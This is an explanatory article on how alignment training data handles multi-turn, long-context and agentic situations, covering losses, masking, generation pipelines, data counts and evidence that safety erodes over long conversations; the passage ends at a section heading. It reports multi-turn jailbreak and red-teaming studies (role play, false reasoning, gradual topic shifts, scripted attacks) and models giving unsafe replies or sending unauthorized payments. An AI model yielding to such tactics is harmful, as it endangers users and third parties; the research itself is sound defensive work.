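# Multi-turn, long-context and agentic situations in generated alignment data

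## What do single-turn, multi-turn, long-context and agentic training data look like?

Alignment data is the set of examples developers use to teach a language model which requests to carry out, which to decline, and how. They use it in post-training, which follows pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of general text. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a pretrained model that continues a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

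Language models now write most alignment data, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of development practice that cites the reports on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. People used to write nearly all of it. The typical item is short, with one user message and one reply. Deployed models also handle long conversations, files of several hundred pages, and jobs in which they operate software over dozens of steps. Whether training on short exchanges prepares a model for these situations is disputed.

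### How the data trains a model

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given replies. Training raises the probability of each token of the reply, given everything that comes before it. The user's message is part of the input, but trainers leave it out of the calculation, because they want a model that answers requests and have no use for one that writes them. Practitioners call this masking. *TriPhysBench* (2026), which trains agents to solve physics problems, uses a loss (the quantity that training drives down) that comes to this for a single example:

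$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the record that follows it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that token. The mask $m_j$ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to write and 0 for the rest. A token with a mask of 0 adds no term of its own to the loss, but it stays visible to the model and can influence everything after it.

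Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same history with one marked better. Often a separate reward model learns from the pairs to give each reply a score $r$. It treats the probability that the chosen reply beats the rejected one as $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ maps any difference to a value between 0 and 1, and training increases that probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In both cases, "better" means only better than the other reply. Lambert points out that the model can still learn from a pair in which both replies are wrong.

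Reinforcement learning doesn't use prewritten replies. The model generates its own, called rollouts, and a reward model or a program scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A generated data set for reinforcement learning therefore consists of situations to respond to and some way of scoring the responses. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

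### How a pipeline writes the data

A generation pipeline usually starts from seed prompts, which are existing requests that a generator model uses to write new ones. The same model or a different one then writes replies, a judge model scores them, and a filter removes duplicates and failures.

*PIKA* (2025) generates single-turn data from personas instead of seed prompts. GPT-4o receives a persona, perhaps a specialist in medicine or law, and writes a demanding question to match. The pipeline uses each persona only once to keep the questions varied. It then samples several replies from a model whose only input is the question. A reward model scores each reply, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies become a preference pair.

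Some pipelines add rounds of revision. Anthropic's researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, built a set of chats in which a user wants advice on an ethical dilemma:

1. They split the company's constitution, its document on how its model Claude should behave, into sections.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's prompt.
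4. Claude reviewed the prompt and improved it.
5. A reply followed, written under extra instructions that encouraged conduct in line with the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole transcript beside the relevant section and rewrote the reply.

Improving the replies in the last step reduced misbehavior much more than improving the prompts in step 4, at least when every example was a chat about a dilemma. Without the last step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios, compared with about 1% when the step was included. Skipping the prompt improvements gave a rate of 2%, a difference within the margin of error.

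Agentic data requires a more complex pipeline. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) starts with a random first name, then generates a user profile, a story, a series of tool calls and a final action that might leak private information. The pipeline generates more cases than it needs, then discards weak and near-identical ones.

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such pipelines, observes that in all of them training operates only on the replies that the pipeline sampled, so the sampling limits which behaviors the data can teach. The data is also limited to the situations that the generator wrote, because a judge or filter can't select a situation, such as a thirty-step payment job, that was never generated.

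### Turns, histories, trajectories and context length

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. The history is everything in the model's input before its next reply, including user messages, earlier replies and any tool calls and results. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) write a conversation of $T$ turns as $(q_1, r_1, \dots, q_T, r_T)$, with $q$ for inputs and $r$ for replies. The history before reply $t$ is $h_t = (q_1, r_1, \dots, q_t)$, and the model is a probability distribution over replies given that history. A single-turn conversation is the case $T = 1$.

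The model receives a single question, a long conversation or an agent's records in the same form, as one string of tokens. Code called a chat template labels each message with a role (system for the developer's standing instructions, user for the person, assistant for the model), joins the messages end to end, and adds a marker that prompts the model to continue as the assistant.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and adapt. In their account an agentic model is a language model plus a harness, the code around it that executes its tool calls and feeds back the results. The full record of a run, from the instructions to the final answer, is a trajectory. Each step in it has three parts in the notation of *ACC* (2026): some reasoning, an action, and the tool's response. *ACC* calls such a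 step a turn as well. That usage invites confusion, because an agent may take thirty steps after a single user message, and by the definition above the whole run is then one turn.

Context length is the number of tokens the model is working from when it writes, and the context window is the upper limit. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the output counts toward the limit, as does everything in the request, including the system prompt, tool definitions, documents and tool results. The company's current models have a window of a million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a message of 100,000 tokens is about as long as a 250-page book.

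Turns, tokens and steps can vary independently. Eight quick exchanges may come to fewer tokens than this section.

### One request in four formats

Suppose a bookkeeper wants to move $40,000 out of an employer's account without the owner's authorization. A generator could write this scenario in four ways. The sizes below are invented, but they show the proportions.

| Format | Turns | Tool calls | Tokens in the history before the final reply | Tokens that SFT trains on |
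|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single question | 1 | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Conversation | 8 | 0 | 1,450 | 150 or 1,200 |
| Long file | 1 | 0 | 100,000 | 800 |
| Agent with a payment tool | 1 | 30 | 25,000 | 3,200 |

In a single-turn example, a bookkeeper asks how to get $40,000 out of the company's account without the owner having to approve it. All the evidence is in that one sentence. The model has to recognize that the request is harmful and decline it. It must also avoid over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, when another user asks how to set up a transfer that needs two approvals. The training signal applies only to the reply.

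In an eight-turn conversation, a bookkeeper starts by asking how approval limits work in business banking. Over the next few turns, the bookkeeper asks what happens to payments just under the limit and whether one person can both create and release a payment. In the seventh message, the bookkeeper mentions that the owner is away on holiday, and in the eighth asks for a schedule that splits $40,000 into payments below the limit. That last request could be routine on its own, so the model has to consider it together with the earlier messages. The model should still answer the first question, which is a reasonable one to ask.

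Lambert describes two common practices for training on multi-turn conversations. Trainers either mask the earlier replies and train only on the final one, or mask the user's messages and train on every reply. Suppose the generated conversation shows the assistant explaining at turn six how to stay under the limit, then refusing at turn eight. Training on every reply teaches the slip along with the refusal. Masking the earlier replies avoids that, but then the model can't learn from the data where it should have become wary. Preference data has a similar gap, since labelers normally compare replies only at the last message. With either mask, the model learns from a history that someone else wrote but must later continue its own, a mismatch that *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) discusses as exposure bias.

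In one long-context example, the user pastes in 250 pages of company correspondence and asks the model to write out every open payment request as a bank order. In an email around page 140, the sender asks for $40,000 to go to a new account that day and says there is no need to trouble the owner. Nothing in the user's own message looks wrong. The model has to find the email, notice that the authorization is missing, and hold back that payment while writing up the legitimate ones.

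The loss is again computed only on the reply, which is less than 1% of the tokens. The file still affects training because the reply depends on it. But if the model misses the email on page 140, the only correction comes from the few words of the reply that concern that email. *ACC* describes the same weakness for tool results in agent training and calls it a "supervision blind spot," where text outside the loss shapes the model only indirectly, through the unmasked tokens that follow.

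**An agent with a payment tool.** The user asks the model in one line to clear today's open invoices. Over thirty steps, the model reads the inbox, looks up invoices, checks a register of approvals and sends payments. At step 19 it opens the email about the $40,000, and the register has no approval for that payment. In training, the results of these tool calls come from either a sandbox, which runs the calls in real software, or a tool emulator, a language model that makes up the results.

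Success now depends on what the model does. It must either avoid using the payment tool for this item or stop and ask the user, and it must report truthfully at the end. A well-worded refusal in the final answer is useless if the model already sent the money at step 20.

The records are also more complicated. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) has an SFT set of 30,395 demonstrations of tool use, and each record contains the system context, the user's task, descriptions of the available tools, the assistant's messages, its tool calls, the tool outputs, and the final response. The tool outputs are included in the input but excluded from the loss. In Lambert's textbook, a figure caption describes masking the tool calls as well, although the main text mentions only the outputs. The recipes in *ACC* and *TriPhysBench* do train on the calls. This difference matters a lot for safety, because if the calls are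 excluded from the loss, SFT doesn't directly train the model's decision to take an action such as making a payment.

Even among the tokens included in the loss, that decision accounts for only about 3%, assuming about 100 tokens per step. The weight of the whole example depends on whether the loss is divided by the number of trained tokens. *TriPhysBench* does this, so a trajectory and a one-line refusal count equally. *Davinci-Tool* sums the loss over tokens without dividing, which would make this trajectory count about twenty times as much as the answer to the single question.

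Preference pairs for agents can be pairs of whole trajectories. *TriPhysBench* masks the opening that both trajectories share, so the comparison covers the steps after they diverge. This suits the payment case, where two runs could be identical up to step 19. In reinforcement learning, according to Lambert, one reward arrives after the entire trajectory. For a run with 29 flawless steps and one unauthorized payment, that reward depends on how the grader weighs the payment against the other steps.

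### Topic coverage and format coverage

Coverage is how well the histories in a model's training data match those it encounters in use. Topic coverage concerns subject matter, such as embezzlement, weapons or medical advice. Format coverage concerns the shape of the history, including the number of turns, the length, the presence of tools, and the kind of system prompt. A data set could hold ten thousand single questions about financial crime, covering every known scheme, yet include no example in which the model has a payment tool. A data set of thirty-step trajectories that all deal with invoices would cover long histories but only one topic.

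Format coverage is also harder to plan for conversations and agent runs, because the model's own replies help determine what comes next. Li and colleagues use this property to distinguish interactive tasks from fixed transcripts. A developer can collect the questions and files that users send and write training examples like them, but the histories a model encounters in a conversation or run depend partly on the model, and they change when training changes it.

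Kutasov and colleagues report an experiment that comes close to varying format while keeping topic fixed. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its reinforcement learning environments for harmlessness were chats without tool calls. The experiment's environments covered diverse topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the users' requests, added tool definitions that were useless for the task, and wrote longer and more varied system prompts. The model then improved faster on honeypot evaluations, which are test scenarios that offer it a tempting way to misbehave. The researchers call the effect substantial in their introduction but "small but significant" where they describe the experiment, and the smaller claim is safer to rely on. The experiment also changed the tools and system prompts together, and some of the new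 prompts tried to make the harmful request look acceptable, which changes the content as well as the format. The researchers hypothesize that such gaps matter because, where safety training doesn't cover enough, the model falls back on expectations learned in pretraining, including how AI characters behave in stories.

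## Why is most generated alignment data single-turn?

The claim that most generated alignment data is single-turn rests on open data sets, because the largest developers publish little about what theirs contain. The open sets support the claim well for safety data and for several large post-training mixtures, but there are exceptions.

### What the counts show

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open text datasets on language model safety, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Researchers built 112 of them purely for evaluation. Only six consist of good interactions between users and models, created for training. Language models wrote all of the text in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Very few datasets record natural use, and 70 of the 144 are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. The review doesn't count multi-turn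 datasets. It lists 88 datasets of chat-style prompts, such as questions and instructions, but these prompts can include earlier messages, so the figure doesn't show how many datasets are single-turn.

Counts from post-training mixtures are firmer evidence. Of the 911,782 examples in the Tülu 3 SFT mix, 95.5% have one user message and one reply, according to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of open post-training data. The Allen Institute for AI later released Dolci, a collection documented in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its preference data for the institute's Instruct model has 259,922 prompts, and the institute lists 10,000 of them, just under 4%, as multi-turn. The true share is probably a little higher, since the prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, may include other multi-turn ones. The institute lists safety prompts separately, with 26,671 in the preference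 data and 110,295 among the 2.15 million SFT prompts, all from the same three existing collections.

Some recipes use far less safety data than that. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses about 4,000 safety examples for SFT, compared with 822,000 examples of multi-turn conversation with tools. *TRACE* (2026) is aimed at multi-turn safety but trains only on 400 single-turn preference pairs, whose preferred replies have a median length of 14 words. It relies on an explicit assumption to connect these pairs with its multi-turn tests.

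General chat data can be mostly multi-turn. *Fixing It in Post* also examined SmolTalk, an open set of about a million examples, and found that 70% are multi-turn.

The best-known exception in safety data is HH-RLHF, an older data set in which people wrote the user's side of the conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model. At every turn, the worker saw two replies, picked one, and carried on from there. The first batch has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, with about four per conversation. For the harmlessness half, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply, so these conversations tended to get worse as they went on. Bai and colleagues considered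 this a thorough way to explore bad behavior but probably not ideal for teaching good behavior.

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes asking workers for four turns per conversation, and most conversations had one to four.

*Llama 2* (2023) gives the average number of turns for several preference sets of that period. Both halves of HH-RLHF average 3.0, and Meta's own set of more than 1.4 million comparisons averages 3.9. In HH-RLHF and Meta's data, a person was talking to the model. The one set with "synthetic" in its name averages 1.0. Sets that researchers built from forum posts and summaries also average 1.0, so human authorship alone doesn't produce conversations.

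### Pipelines start from single questions

The best-documented cause is the choice of seed prompts, since a team that starts from a list of separate questions ends up with one answer to each. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) point out in *ConsistentChat* that well-known generation methods such as Self-Instruct produce pairs of one instruction and one response. Later teams then reuse the resulting data. In Röttger and colleagues' review, 34 of the 59 safety datasets from 2024 draw wholly or partly on older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 from 2023. The Allen Institute reused safety prompts from Tülu 3 in Olmo 3. The 4,000 safety examples in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* came from an earlier NVIDIA model's data, whose prompts came from four existing datasets.

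Seeds from real use are mostly short as well. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, reports that over 60% of conversations in WildChat and 67% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, two large chat logs, consist of a single message and reply. The remaining third or more continue, but a pipeline can discard the later turns. In *TURNWISE*, for example, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) keep only the first turn of multi-turn seed conversations, though they do so to build new conversations around it.

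When the seeds are conversations, generated data can keep that format. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own replies, drew on red-team conversations and treated each human turn as a prompt. So the evidence that format follows the seeds is good, but it doesn't explain why developers mostly didn't extend their single questions into conversations when they could have.

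### Someone has to write the other seven turns

One possible reason is the number of conversations there could be. Suppose a user has $b$ meaningfully different moves at each turn and the model has $m$ kinds of reply. The number of different histories before reply $t$ is then

$$b^{t}\,m^{t-1}$$

The rapid growth in possible conversation histories is a weak explanation for why most generated alignment data is single-turn. With five user moves and two kinds of reply (help or refuse), there are 5 possible histories before the first reply and 50 million before the eighth, so ten thousand dialogues would reach at most 0.02% of the histories before the eighth. But there are also too many possible single questions to list, and developers sample from those anyway.

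A more practical obstacle is that a conversation needs a believable user. The user has to react to the model's replies, so a generator can't just take eight questions from a list and expect a real exchange. Graf and colleagues name user simulation as a reason why multi-turn data is hard to collect at scale, along with the expense of hiring people. (Whether simulated users resemble real ones is a further problem.)

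*HelpSteer2* (2024), an open preference data set, shows how much work it takes to keep the two sides of a conversation consistent, even when the user's messages are real. The team took conversations from ShareGPT, a collection shared by ChatGPT users, but discarded the original replies because of possible license restrictions. Each new reply had to fit the user's next message, so the team fine-tuned a model to fill in missing replies. They improved this model by reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to favor replies consistent with later messages. Finally, they sampled 16 candidates for every reply and ranked them, partly with another model trained on users' messages. Single-turn examples don't need this work because no user message follows the reply.

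Mistakes also accumulate over a dialogue. If each turn independently has a 95% chance of being usable, all eight turns of an eight-turn dialogue will be usable only 66% of the time. A developer who wants 10,000 clean dialogues would have to generate about 15,000. In practice the turns are probably not independent, since a generator that has wandered off topic at turn three will probably still be off topic at turn four.

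Chen and colleagues report that simulated dialogues often drift off topic, and they tested whether training on more consistent conversations produces a better model. They sorted ShareGPT conversations by consistency and fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three separate sets of about 10,000 conversations: the most consistent, the least consistent and a random sample. The model trained on the most consistent conversations did best on both consistency and general conversational ability.

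To limit drift, they first write all of the user's questions, following one of nine typical patterns such as problem solving or teaching, and then write all the replies in one pass. This produced about 15,000 conversations, so drift is manageable in ordinary chat. The method suits safety data less well, because writing the questions before the replies makes it hard to portray a user who rewords a request after a refusal.

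### Judges and preference pairs favor one reply

Both replies in a preference pair must respond to the same conversation history, which is easy to arrange when the history is one question. Two conversations that a pipeline generates separately usually diverge at the first reply. By the eighth turn they may be about different things, so comparing their last replies is of little use for training a reward model.

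Preference pairs can still be multi-turn. Meta's annotators compared replies at each turn of a live dialogue, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes splitting each dialogue into one example per turn. The multi-turn pairs in *Olmo 3* differ only in the last reply. The Allen Institute chose this format to avoid ranking conversations that are better at one turn and worse at another. Graf and colleagues put the original seed question last so that an existing preference pair stays usable.

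Such pairs miss a mistake at an earlier turn, like the one at turn six of the bookkeeper's conversation, and a single score for the whole conversation doesn't show which turn went wrong. *MUSE* (2025) deals with this by searching a tree of possible attack conversations. It computes a risk score for each intermediate turn from the branches that pass through it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the turn becomes a training example, with the model's own safer rewrite as the preferred reply. This works, but it requires a search, while a single-turn pipeline would need only one verdict.

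Comparing two replies at a known turn seems to be much easier than finding the turn that matters. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were slightly more accurate on the first turn than on later ones, where accuracy was nearly constant. So earlier turns don't make a reply much harder to judge, at least in conversations as short as those in HH-RLHF.

### What a dialogue costs

Long conversations take more compute to generate because the models reread them. An estimate can use the sizes from the bookkeeper example, 50 tokens for a user message and 150 for a reply. (Human preference data for Llama 3 averages 44.5 and 284, so these replies are fairly short.) One model writes the user's messages and another writes the replies. Each call produces one message, and the model reads everything before it. The estimate leaves out instructions, judges and failed attempts.

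With messages of $u$ tokens, replies of $r$ tokens and $T$ turns, the two models together read

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[tu+(t-1)r\big]+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-1)(u+r) = uT^2 + rT(T-1)$$

tokens per dialogue. That is 50 tokens for one turn and 11,600 for eight.

| | 10,000 single exchanges | 10,000 eight-turn dialogues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 20,000 | 160,000 | 8 |
| Tokens written | 2 million | 16 million | 8 |
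| Tokens read | 0.5 million | 116 million | 232 |
| Total tokens | 2.5 million | 132 million | 53 |

The factor of 53 somewhat overstates the difference, because the dialogues contain eight times as many replies. Per reply, they use 6.6 times as many tokens. If the server stores its computations for text it has already processed, each model processes each message only once, and the total falls to about 30 million tokens, or 12 times the single-turn figure. A judge that checked every reply in context would add 80,000 calls and 72 million tokens for the dialogues, compared with 10,000 calls and 2 million tokens for the single exchanges.

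At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the single exchanges cost $12.50 and the dialogues $660. The dialogues cost far more, but $660 is still trivial for anyone who trains language models, so generation cost can't explain much of the shortage of eight-turn text conversations. Cost matters more for agents. If the history of a thirty-step run grows evenly to 25,000 tokens and the model processes it again at each step, 10,000 runs use nearly 4 billion tokens and cost about $19,000, excluding sandboxes and checking.

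Training on multi-turn data also takes more compute. An eight-turn dialogue is 1,600 tokens long as a single training example, but 7,200 tokens when split into one example per turn, as with Meta's preference data, because the earlier messages repeat. Length was once a hard limit, too. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which would hold all eight turns of the bookkeeper's conversation but only 4% of the 100,000-token file.

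### Benchmarks gave little reason to change

A developer who tests only single questions won't see what single-turn training misses. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports results for two 3-billion-parameter models that handle images as well as text and had single-turn safety training. They scored about 73 for safety on single-turn tests, but 27 and 24 on multi-turn tests. To a developer who saw only the single-turn scores, more complicated data would have looked like a waste of effort.

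The evidence that benchmarks shaped the data is circumstantial. Röttger and colleagues found that 16 of 29 leading model releases reported safety results. These releases most often used the open datasets TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and BBQ, which tests for social bias in question answering. Neither requires a conversation. But 11 of the 16 releases also relied on undisclosed data, and nobody outside those companies knows how many turns it had.

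### What tool use has changed by 2026

Several of these obstacles have shrunk, largely because developers wanted capable agents. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports a new emphasis on multi-step and multi-turn tasks in its SFT data. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds generated search trajectories that average 12 tool calls, plus 84,864 examples of work in a computer terminal. *TrajLong* (2026) uses two open NVIDIA subsets, which contain 278,880 records of customer-service conversations and 707,052 records of tool calling. It trains on sequences of up to 131,072 tokens, 32 times the length used for Llama 2.

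Cost and sequence length are therefore no longer good reasons to generate only single-turn data. Generating the user's side is also routine now, at least for cooperative users. In one function-calling dataset in *Olmo 3*, language models wrote the user requests, tool results and assistant messages for 200,000 trajectories, 42.3% of which have several user turns. The Allen Institute found it easier to generate several user turns than several tool calls per request. Conversations in some datasets are still fairly short, however. *MT-OSC* (2026) notes that those in ToolACE, a widely used tool-calling dataset, have at most four turns.

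The benchmark problem has also eased. *Defensive M2S* (2026) cites a multi-turn safety test with 4,053 dialogues, and *TRACE* shows that researchers may now test on conversations even when they train on single requests.

Safety data has changed less. Some open work still separates safety from tool use, as Anthropic described for Claude 4. *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) generates safety prompts from templates, samples several answers to each, and mixes them with the part of Dolci that excludes tool use. Some safety data is multi-turn, such as the 11,270 generated dialogues for models that handle images in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026). But these dialogues take their starting scenarios from three existing safety sets, so the older sets still determine which harms the conversations cover.

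The remaining obstacles are ones that tool-use pipelines never had to solve. A simulated customer can ask openly for a refund, but a simulated attacker has to hide its purpose and adapt to refusals. Grading also differs, because a program can check whether an agent changed the right booking but can't determine the turn at which the assistant should have become suspicious of the bookkeeper. Someone has to decide that before a judge model can apply the standard to thousands of conversations.

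## Does safe behavior weaken over a long conversation?

Long conversations contain more failures than short ones even if the model never gets worse, because every turn is another chance to fail. Suppose a model has a constant 1% risk of giving an unsafe reply at each turn, whatever came before. The chance of at least one unsafe reply in 50 turns is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

Finding an unsafe reply in 40% of long conversations doesn't by itself show that safety weakened. Safety weakens only if the risk per turn rises as the conversation goes on.

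Let $h_t$ be the risk at turn $t$ given that all earlier replies were safe, which statisticians call the hazard. The probability that a conversation of $T$ turns stays safe throughout is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

*TRACE* uses this product to prove that if the hazard never falls below some minimum $p_{\min}$, the chance of a fully safe conversation is at most $(1-p_{\min})^T$. This bound reflects risk accumulating over turns, and it holds even if safe behavior doesn't weaken. Very different hazards can also give the same total. If a model's hazard rises linearly from 0.04% at turn 1 to 1.96% at turn 50, its chance of failing at least once in 50 turns is again 39.5%. Yet in a single-turn test it would appear about 25 times safer than the model with the constant 1% hazard.

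If the risk per turn is constant, anything that makes single replies safer also makes long conversations safer. Single-turn training data may be enough to cut that risk from 1% to 0.1%, which would bring the 50-turn figure down to 4.9%. If the risk rises during the conversation, the model is failing after the kind of history that single-turn data doesn't contain.

Even a measured rise in unsafe replies is hard to interpret, because several things change during a conversation. The user's messages may become harder to answer safely, and any earlier unsafe replies stay in the history. The history also gets longer, which may affect safety even when the added text isn't a real conversation. The cleanest test is to send the same message after histories of different lengths. Comparing scores from different tests, as with the drop in *SaFeR-Steer*, doesn't show which of these changes is responsible.

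OpenAI has made the stronger claim, that safety weakens, about ChatGPT. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), its statement about people who use ChatGPT in acute crises, acknowledges that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. The statement includes no measurements of this weakening, and a constant risk of failure at each message could also produce the example. Still, OpenAI can see far more long conversations than outside researchers can.

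### A hostile user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured the share of safe replies at each point in a conversation, so their result can't be explained by longer conversations giving a model more chances to fail. One copy of a model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, and another copy of the same model replied. Salmani and Lewis tested three open models on two requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply. The long version of the experiment had 2,500 conversations for each combination of model and request.

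| Model | Request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The risk per reply rose. In every row, at least two-thirds of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a six-turn test would have caught most of it.

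The cause is less clear. The classifier labeled more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on, even as the replies got worse. But a user can still pursue a harmful request through harmless-looking messages, and Salmani and Lewis don't claim to have separated the effect of length from the effects of repetition or the model's earlier concessions. The study used only two requests, so it shows that a steep decline can happen, but not how common it is.

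*TAF-MED* (2026) reports unsafe replies both by turn and by conversation, using 4,000 conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies was 26.4% at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one. Of the 2,915 conversations with a clearly safe first reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. That figure would have been about 46% if each reply had carried an independent 26.4% risk. The risk therefore rose, though not steadily, and the second message may simply have been harder to answer safely than the first. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, the median score also fell more at the second turn (from about 9.5 to 6.5) than at the third (to 5.5).

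*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tests a broader range of attacks. It contains 4,053 dialogues in English and Chinese, each with three to ten turns, set in 22 scenarios and covering six areas of harm. Human annotators played the hostile user, adapting their messages to the replies of one of three models. They used seven tactics, including role play, false reasoning and gradual changes of topic. Cao and colleagues then tested 19 models on these dialogues. At each turn, the tested model saw the recorded history instead of its own earlier replies, and a judge model scored its new reply from 1 to 10.

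The overall attack success rates don't show whether a model becomes less safe as a conversation continues or just has more chances to fail. A dialogue's score is the lowest score of any turn, and anything below 7 counts as a successful attack. The lowest of ten scores tends to be lower than the lowest of three, so longer dialogues tend to do worse even if the model's typical reply stays the same. By this measure, Baichuan2-7B-Chat was the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 69.6%, and ChatGPT-4o was the least vulnerable.

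Under attacks that used false reasoning, scores by turn fluctuated for three turns and then fell after the fourth, especially for aggression and for ethics, which here covers self-harm and abuse. The conversation histories were fixed, so a tested model's own earlier concessions can't explain the fall, although concessions by the model recorded in those histories might. The annotators were also steering each dialogue toward harm, so the later messages were probably harder to handle safely. Gradual changes of topic, a tactic that seems to depend on a long conversation, had little effect on the four strong models that Cao and colleagues examined in detail.

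Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, used language models to generate a larger set of 10,389 scripted attacks. Each attack has two to six messages, and the set covers 2,665 distinct harmful aims in 26 categories. They fine-tuned models to write attacks, kept the attacks that worked on several target models, rewrote the borderline ones, and repeated the process. On the first attempt, 75% or 80% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, depending on the judge, compared with 40% or 70% for the strongest older set.

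A model can look safe in a harm category when tested with a single turn, then fail over several turns. Song and colleagues compared single-turn and six-turn attacks in the five categories with the lowest single-turn attack success rates. With six turns, the success rate rose by up to 44.8%. A developer who used single-turn results to decide where to add safety data would have given these categories the lowest priority.

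I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

A different generator wrote the single-turn prompts, while the six-turn attacks were included because they had already worked on other models. Picking the five lowest scores out of 26 also exaggerates any rise, since some of them were probably low by chance. The measured success rate also depends on the judge. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83% of attacks as successful and a GPT judge only 27%. Human reviewers agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of a sample from that model and with the GPT judge on 13%.

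### Ordinary loss of earlier instructions

A model can also fail late in a conversation when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a business owner tells the assistant in the first message never to schedule a payment above $10,000 without approval, and twenty turns later it schedules an unapproved one. The closest evidence for this kind of failure comes from tests of ordinary ability.

Laban, Hayashi et al. (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks either all at once or piece by piece through a simulated user. Across six generation tasks, performance was 39% lower on average when the task came piece by piece. The models lost some of their ability, but mainly they became less reliable. Once a model went wrong, it usually didn't recover.

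Later work questions how much of this loss the conversation itself causes. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) rewrote 750 questions as conversational clues and added a control in which the model received all the clues in one message. For some systems, much of the loss also appeared in the control, so the rewording caused that part. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that performance drops because models misread what the user wants, not because they lose ability. A method they designed to correct this misreading reduced the drop significantly.

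Newer models still have the problem, at least when users change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 and found drops of up to roughly 30% from single-turn accuracy. But in *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how personal assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 stayed correct across all three conversation states on 76 of 100 items. The open models were much less stable.

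Some of the larger figures could reflect a constant risk accumulating over many turns. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), users added requirements to a program over eight turns, and between 40% and 73% of tasks lost previously correct behavior, depending on the model. A constant risk of 7% to 17% for each of the seven additions would give the same totals. The losses were concentrated in certain kinds of change, such as requests for error handling, which suggests that the type of request mattered as well as its timing.

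Studies that measure individual turns often don't find a gradual decline. On medical questions from real patients in *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, then roughly leveled off. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) used a game where the model plays a character who must keep waiting instead of eating, and estimated the hazard, which is the chance of failing at a given step after lasting until then. GPT-4o-mini's hazard was nearly flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's peaked in the first few steps, and Llama-3.1-8B's peaked early and rose again near the end.

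These tests don't measure safety, and ordinary confusion probably doesn't explain all of the safety failures. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested child safety over repeated follow-up questions. Replies to harmless prompts generally held steady, and most of the decline was on sensitive topics such as self-harm, family and sexual content.

### A distressed user whom the model gradually follows

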